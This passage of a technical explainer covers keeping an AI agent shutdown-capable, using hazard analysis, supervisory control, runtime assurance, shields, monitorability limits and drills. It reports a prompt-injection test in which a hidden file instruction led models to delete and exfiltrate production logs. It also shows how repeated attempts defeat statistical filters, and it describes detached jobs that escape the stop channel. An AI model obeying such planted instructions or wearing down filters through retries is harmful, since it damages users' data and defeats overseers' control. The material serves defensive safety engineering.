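Neither requirement prevents a human from restarting the agent too soon. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an operator who takes a faulty agent out of use, wrongly concludes that it is safe and restarts it. The engineer can add a label "cleared", for states in which someone has found and fixed the cause, and require AG(restart → cleared). The check then catches a restart without an investigation, but not one that follows a mistaken investigation.

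### The people in the channel

The stop channel includes the people who notice a problem and give the order. Hardware tests leave them out, but the hazard analysis used by Barrett and colleagues, called STPA, covers them. It examines each action that a controller can take, such as using a kill switch, and looks for ways in which that action could be unsafe or have no effect. For the file server, the categories might look like this:

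| What goes wrong with the order | Example | What to add to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The person on duty doesn't see the alert | Need states that nobody has noticed |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The operator misreads an alert and halts an urgent file recovery | The harm caused by an unnecessary stop |
| It comes too late | The operator asks a manager first, and the deletion finishes | The time taken to notice and decide |
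| It lasts for the wrong time | The operator restarts the agent before anyone fixes the fault | Whether someone has cleared the restart |
| It has no effect | The console has lost its permission to halt jobs | The condition of the channel |

The categories help an engineer find missing states and moves but give no probabilities. Barrett and colleagues call their table of causes preliminary. It covers a simple arrangement in which humans directly control a system that contains an AI. It leaves out both groups of interacting agents and people who deliberately undermine control.

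People must first notice that the system needs to be stopped, which can be difficult if the agent works faster than they can follow. Barrett and colleagues observe that the controller may then have to predict what the AI will do instead of reacting to it, and that such predictions may be poor. Some people notice the problem but do nothing. An organisation may be unwilling to switch off a system because the organisation depends on the revenue or the service, or because its managers have staked their reputations on the project. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition covers this reluctance only to the extent that the agent's own behaviour causes it.

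The person who notices a problem also needs the authority to act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. This saves the time it takes to find a manager but leads to more unnecessary stops, so it works best for interventions that cause little disruption and can be reversed. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that human decisions must change what the system does. In their example of a diagnostic tool, a doctor who disagrees with the AI must be able to correct its conclusion, and the system must then use the corrected version.

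The night operator may have the authority to stop the agent but no valid login, or may never have used the console. The engineer can include these conditions in the flag, so that the channel counts as "up" only when the machinery works and someone on duty has the authority, login and training to use it. The formula for need states then fails if the agent can start a deletion while the only trained operator is off duty.

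Human error can easily account for most of the probability that a stop channel fails. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a safety function into a sensor, a unit that decides and a device that acts, and the function fails if any of the three fails. In a stop channel, people often notice the problem and decide what to do. If they fail to notice or act in time in one emergency out of ten, and the machinery fails independently, the probability that the stop fails is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.036 ≈ 0.132 with monthly tests of the machinery and 0.108 with weekly ones.

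A useful drill therefore starts with the alert that should prompt someone to press the stop button. The company could start a deletion of disposable files at night, without warning the person on duty, and measure how long the agent and everything it started take to halt. It would have to repeat the drill after staff changes and software updates. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, warn that controls often decay because a long period without accidents makes an organisation complacent. They recommend regular audits, and reviews of any change that could weaken the controls.

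## Keeping the property true in the running system

A model checker can show that the file-server agent is able to enter a trap, but it can't keep the agent out. To do that, the company can put a program between the agent and its tools that refuses certain calls. Engineers in supervisory control call such a program a supervisor and call AG EF "nonblocking". They have an algorithm for working out which calls the supervisor must refuse.

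### Working out what to refuse

A supervisor can only forbid controllable moves, and it cannot make the agent do anything. In the seven-state model, the controllable moves include the agent's requests to start a task, a deletion or a detached job. A deletion that has already started will finish whatever the supervisor does, so the move from Batch to Loss is uncontrollable. The engineer should treat the operator's moves as uncontrollable too, even if the software could block them, because a supervisor that can overrule the operator could prevent a shutdown or override.

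The algorithm is a loop:

1. Search backward from Stopped and discard every state that has no path to it.
2. Discard every state that has an uncontrollable move to a discarded state.
3. Repeat both steps on the states that are left, until neither step discards anything.
4. Refuse every controllable move from a remaining state to a discarded one.

In the first round, step 1 discards Detached. Only Working leads there, and the supervisor can refuse that move, so step 2 discards nothing. In the second round, all six remaining states have a path to Stopped, so the loop ends. The supervisor refuses only detached jobs, which has the same effect as removing the agent's permission to start them. Larger models often need more rounds, because discarding one state can remove another's last path to a stop.

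Now suppose a job also detaches by itself whenever the network connection drops. No supervisor can block a network fault, so step 2 discards Working. The next round discards Idle, Batch and Loss, whose only paths to Stopped go through Working. Idle is the start state, so no supervisor can keep AG EF stopped true, and the company has to change the system. It could extend the stop channel to detached jobs, or make jobs end when the connection drops. If the operator could also stop the agent from Idle, a supervisor would exist, but it would never let the agent start work.

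In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) found this kind of problem with an agent that tests, scans and deploys software. They treat tool results and human decisions as uncontrollable. An incident may lead the company to freeze all releases after a rollout has started, and the new version could still go live unless the supervisor can refuse a later step. They found that safe deployment requires such a step, which a two-phase rollout provides. Their marked states are finished tasks, so an engineer using the method for shutdown has to mark the stopped states instead. The guarantee holds in the running system only if the model tracks that system accurately and no action bypasses the supervisor.

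A language model that receives a refusal may try again, and each attempt is another paid call. Gu and Zhu show that the least restrictive supervisor can be arbitrarily more intrusive, measured in refusals or calls, than a stricter one that is also safe. In their deployment example, the agent may ask to deploy too early once the tests are done. If the probability of such a request is above 43/60, the least intrusive supervisor makes the agent run the security scan before the tests.

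### Limits on steps and on time

A nonblocking system may still take arbitrarily long to reach a marked state. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that can always get back to its customers but may shuttle between two storage zones indefinitely. The paper's stronger property requires every route from an unmarked state to reach a marked one within a fixed limit of N moves.

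This is a limit on every path, like AF≤N, so if only Stopped were marked in the file server, the supervisor would have to cut off the agent's work every few moves and leave it waiting for a stop order. It is better to mark Working, StopSent and Stopped, the states in which the operator can order a stop or has already done so. With N = 2, the supervisor must prevent a second deletion right after the first, because the only route short enough is Batch → Loss → Working. With N = 4, it can allow two deletions in a row but not three. Either limit rules out an agent that deletes forever, which ordinary nonblocking allows.

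A limit on moves doesn't limit time, so an agent could still sit in Loss for a week. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*, therefore count clock ticks. A supervisor cannot ordinarily stop time from passing, but some events are "forcible", meaning the supervisor can make sure one happens before the next tick. For the file server, a forcible event might be a routine that returns the agent to Working. Different groups of marked states can have different limits. The vehicle in this version must reach a customer zone within 10 minutes and its charger within 18, and a shutdown specification could similarly set one limit for stopping and another for manual control.

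For both properties, if any supervisor can meet the limits, there is a least restrictive one, which allows everything that any other acceptable supervisor allows. Each acceptable supervisor can be treated as the set of event sequences it permits, and the least restrictive supervisor permits the union of these sets. Every sequence in the union comes from one of the original sets, which also contains the sequence's prefixes. The sequence therefore stays within the limits and can still be completed as it could in that set. That set also contains the sequence extended by any uncontrollable event that might come next. The union is therefore acceptable, and no acceptable set is larger.

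### Handing over to a backup

Runtime assurance replaces the controller rather than just refusing single moves. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, engineers pair an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that they can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how a monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. For the file server, the backup might be a short program that pauses the tools, closes open jobs and halts the agent.

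The switch to the backup has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that by the time an ordinary monitor detects a coming violation, the system may already be somewhere it cannot recover from. Before every step, their assurance mechanism therefore simulates the main controller's planned actions. If the plan leads back to a region where the backup is sure to keep the system safe, the mechanism carries out the first action and stores the rest. Otherwise, it follows the plan it stored last time and then switches permanently to the backup. On the file server, this method would reject any plan that includes a detached job, because nothing the agent does afterwards can return the system to that region.

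*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates the proof that such a handover works. The proof has two main parts. The first shows that the monitor checks often enough that nothing bad can happen unseen between two checks. A monitor that checked the file server every 30 seconds could miss an entire 25-second deletion. The second shows that the backup brings the system back to low risk within a set number of checks, without passing through a bad state on the way.

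They tested this on driving scenarios, with a check every 0.1 seconds. In one version of a pedestrian crossing, their software proved that recovery takes at most 0.5 seconds and disproved that it takes at most 0.4. For a car following another, it proved that recovery takes at most 0.2 seconds if the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s². With a braking limit of 5 m/s², the proof succeeded only with a very aggressive backup controller, and the separate proof about the checking interval did not finish within an hour.

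Later work extends runtime assurance in ways that bear on shutdown. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adjusts the region from which the backup can recover as the situation changes while the robot runs, instead of fixing it in advance. The method kept a robot safe under injected faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a command leaves the rest of a mission feasible. This is closer to AG EF than a collision check is, because a command that is harmless in itself can still remove the last way to finish the mission.

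### Shields that always permit HALT

Baheri and Wei put a filter between an agent and its tools. The filter is a supervisor that lists the permitted actions for each state and always includes HALT as a fallback. In tests with language models, it blocked forbidden calls and asked the model again, and it halted the agent at the fourth blocked call in a row.

Without the filter, the share of episodes with unsafe outcomes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the seven agents. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome. This is strong evidence that the filter works, but at 95% confidence the average rate of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as 0.29%. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, the researchers hid an instruction in the first file telling the agent to delete production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the largest model did so in 31 of those 39 episodes.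 The filter blocked every such deletion and left that model's success rate on its real task unchanged.

A filter cannot make an agent competent. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, always started with a forbidden call, never finished the task and always ended in HALT. But the filter raised a mid-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

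Baheri and Wei also prove that a filter that permits only HALT meets any risk budget, because the agent's first action ends the task and the risk of harm is zero. They call this filter "safe and useless". It also satisfies AG EF stopped, given their assumption that HALT always works. An engineer can exclude it by also requiring EF done in the start state, where "done" labels a completed task. Their algorithm starts by permitting everything and then forbids one action at a time, keeping the goal reachable where it can. In the sandbox, it forbade 4.2% of state-action pairs, whereas a crude rule against anything seen fewer than ten times in the logs forbade 80.2%.

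A shield can also keep an agent useful by giving it advice. When the shield in *MENTOR* (2026) blocks a call, it names a call that the agent must make first or corrects the arguments. However, its requirements on the order of calls are linear-time formulas, which cannot express AG EF stopped.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for filters that judge each call by a statistical test. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a test that wrongly admits a bad action 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent keeps proposing bad actions, even without hostile intent, the probability that at least one gets through is 0.40 after ten attempts and 0.92 after fifty. The remedy is to compute the whole set of acceptable actions before looking at any proposal and to limit the probability that this set contains even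 one bad action, because repeated attempts cannot then raise the chance of admitting a bad action above that limit.

### What logs cannot confirm

A monitor that observes only a run of the system cannot detect violations of AG EF stopped, so it cannot replace checking a model. A system with a working stop and one without can produce identical logs, and a verdict of either "violated" or "satisfied" would be wrong for one of them. For the same reason, no linear-time formula can express the property.

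*Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes exactly where this limit lies. A monitor can catch every violation of a formula built only from claims about what must hold after every move, and it can confirm a formula built only from claims about what is possible. AG EF stopped combines both kinds of claim. A run could at best refute the AG part and at best confirm the EF part, so a monitor can neither refute nor confirm the whole formula.

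Watching several runs helps only a little. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023) show in *If At First You Don't Succeed* that two runs can refute a claim such as "a server that can receive a query cannot also close the connection" if one run begins with a query and the other with a closure. If the runs first share some events, the monitor must also know that those events always lead to equivalent states, since otherwise the runs may already have been in different states when the query and the closure occurred. Even then, the formulas that become checkable contain no operator for "possible".

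They mention another approach, in which the log also records steps that the system could have taken. For the file server, the log could record every minute whether the console would have accepted a stop order. Such an entry is only as reliable as the test behind it, which may miss a hidden fault such as a lost permission to halt jobs.

### Drills in different kinds of state

A drill produces the run that ordinary logs lack, one in which somebody actually uses the stop. For the file server, the possible results have quite different value:

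| What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| In a drill, the agent stopped during a bulk deletion | EF stopped was true in that state |
| In a drill, the agent was still running 30 seconds after the order | AG(stop-sent → AF≤30 stopped) is false |
| The agent worked for a month and nobody ordered a stop | Nothing about either formula |

A failed drill does not refute EF stopped, because another path may still lead to a stop. If a drill succeeds, it confirms EF stopped only for the state in which it took place and any others that behave the same way. The company therefore needs drills in every kind of state that the model distinguishes: during routine work, early and late in a deletion, and just after a loss. It should also vary conditions that the model leaves out, such as server load. If the result changes with them, the model has merged states that should be separate.

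Drills also provide information that a filter lacks. Wan and colleagues prove that if two situations look the same to a filter but call for different decisions, the filter cannot be both reliable and useful. A stop channel with a hidden fault looks like a working one, so no filter can suspend the agent only when the channel is broken. A drill shows whether the channel works, but the result holds only until a new fault could have occurred. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, adds that safeguards need testing together as well as individually, because a shared failure can disable several at once.

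It is easy to test an override mechanism without testing the person who uses it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a layer of software that checks a robot's actions and asks for human approval of risky ones. In simulation, the layer blocked 100% of the high-risk requests that had no approval, and without the override interface all of them went ahead. But a random number generator supplied the approvals. Qin and colleagues say that they tested the software and not human judgement, which would need a study with real users.

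The experiment also concerned permission to begin an action, whereas an emergency stop has to interrupt one under way. The same software was worse at detecting problems during an action. It detected 61.3% of the violations that the researchers introduced after an action had begun, and only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it ignored the proximity signal outside the settings meant for shared spaces. An operator relying on its alerts would often have had no warning that a stop was needed.

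### When to repeat the check

A result about the file server holds for the tools, permissions and procedures that were in the model. Each of these changes can overturn it:

| Change | How the property can fail |
|---|---|
| A new tool | It adds moves, and one of them may lead to a trap, as the ability to start detached jobs did |
| New permissions | Wider ones can open a route to a trap, and narrower ones can remove the only path to a stop |
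| A new language model | It may never make a move that the path to a stop depends on |
| A changed operator procedure | If two people must approve each stop, a lone night operator has no move to StopSent |

A new language model does not always require a new check. Baheri and Wei's certificate still holds if the environment, interface, permissions, abstraction and notion of harm all stay the same. Companies often bring in new tools along with a new model, and then these conditions no longer hold. Wan and colleagues prove a bound that holds even if someone replaces the model mid-run, as long as the new one cannot bypass the filter. Both results limit harm. A result about shutdown carries over to a new model only if the operator can force a stop whatever the agent does.

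The drills need repeating in any case, since a new model may start more jobs at once or keep the servers busier, and either can change how long a stop takes.

A company can make rechecking hard to forget by letting an agent run only with the versions that were checked. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a contract for high-risk agents in which a component's permission to do a task can depend on its version and on the version of the policy in force. The contract also records the deadline for a human response and the reviewers' workload. After each successful check, the file-server company could store a list of the model, tools, permissions and operator procedure it covered. If anything on the list has changed, the agent does not start until someone reruns the check.
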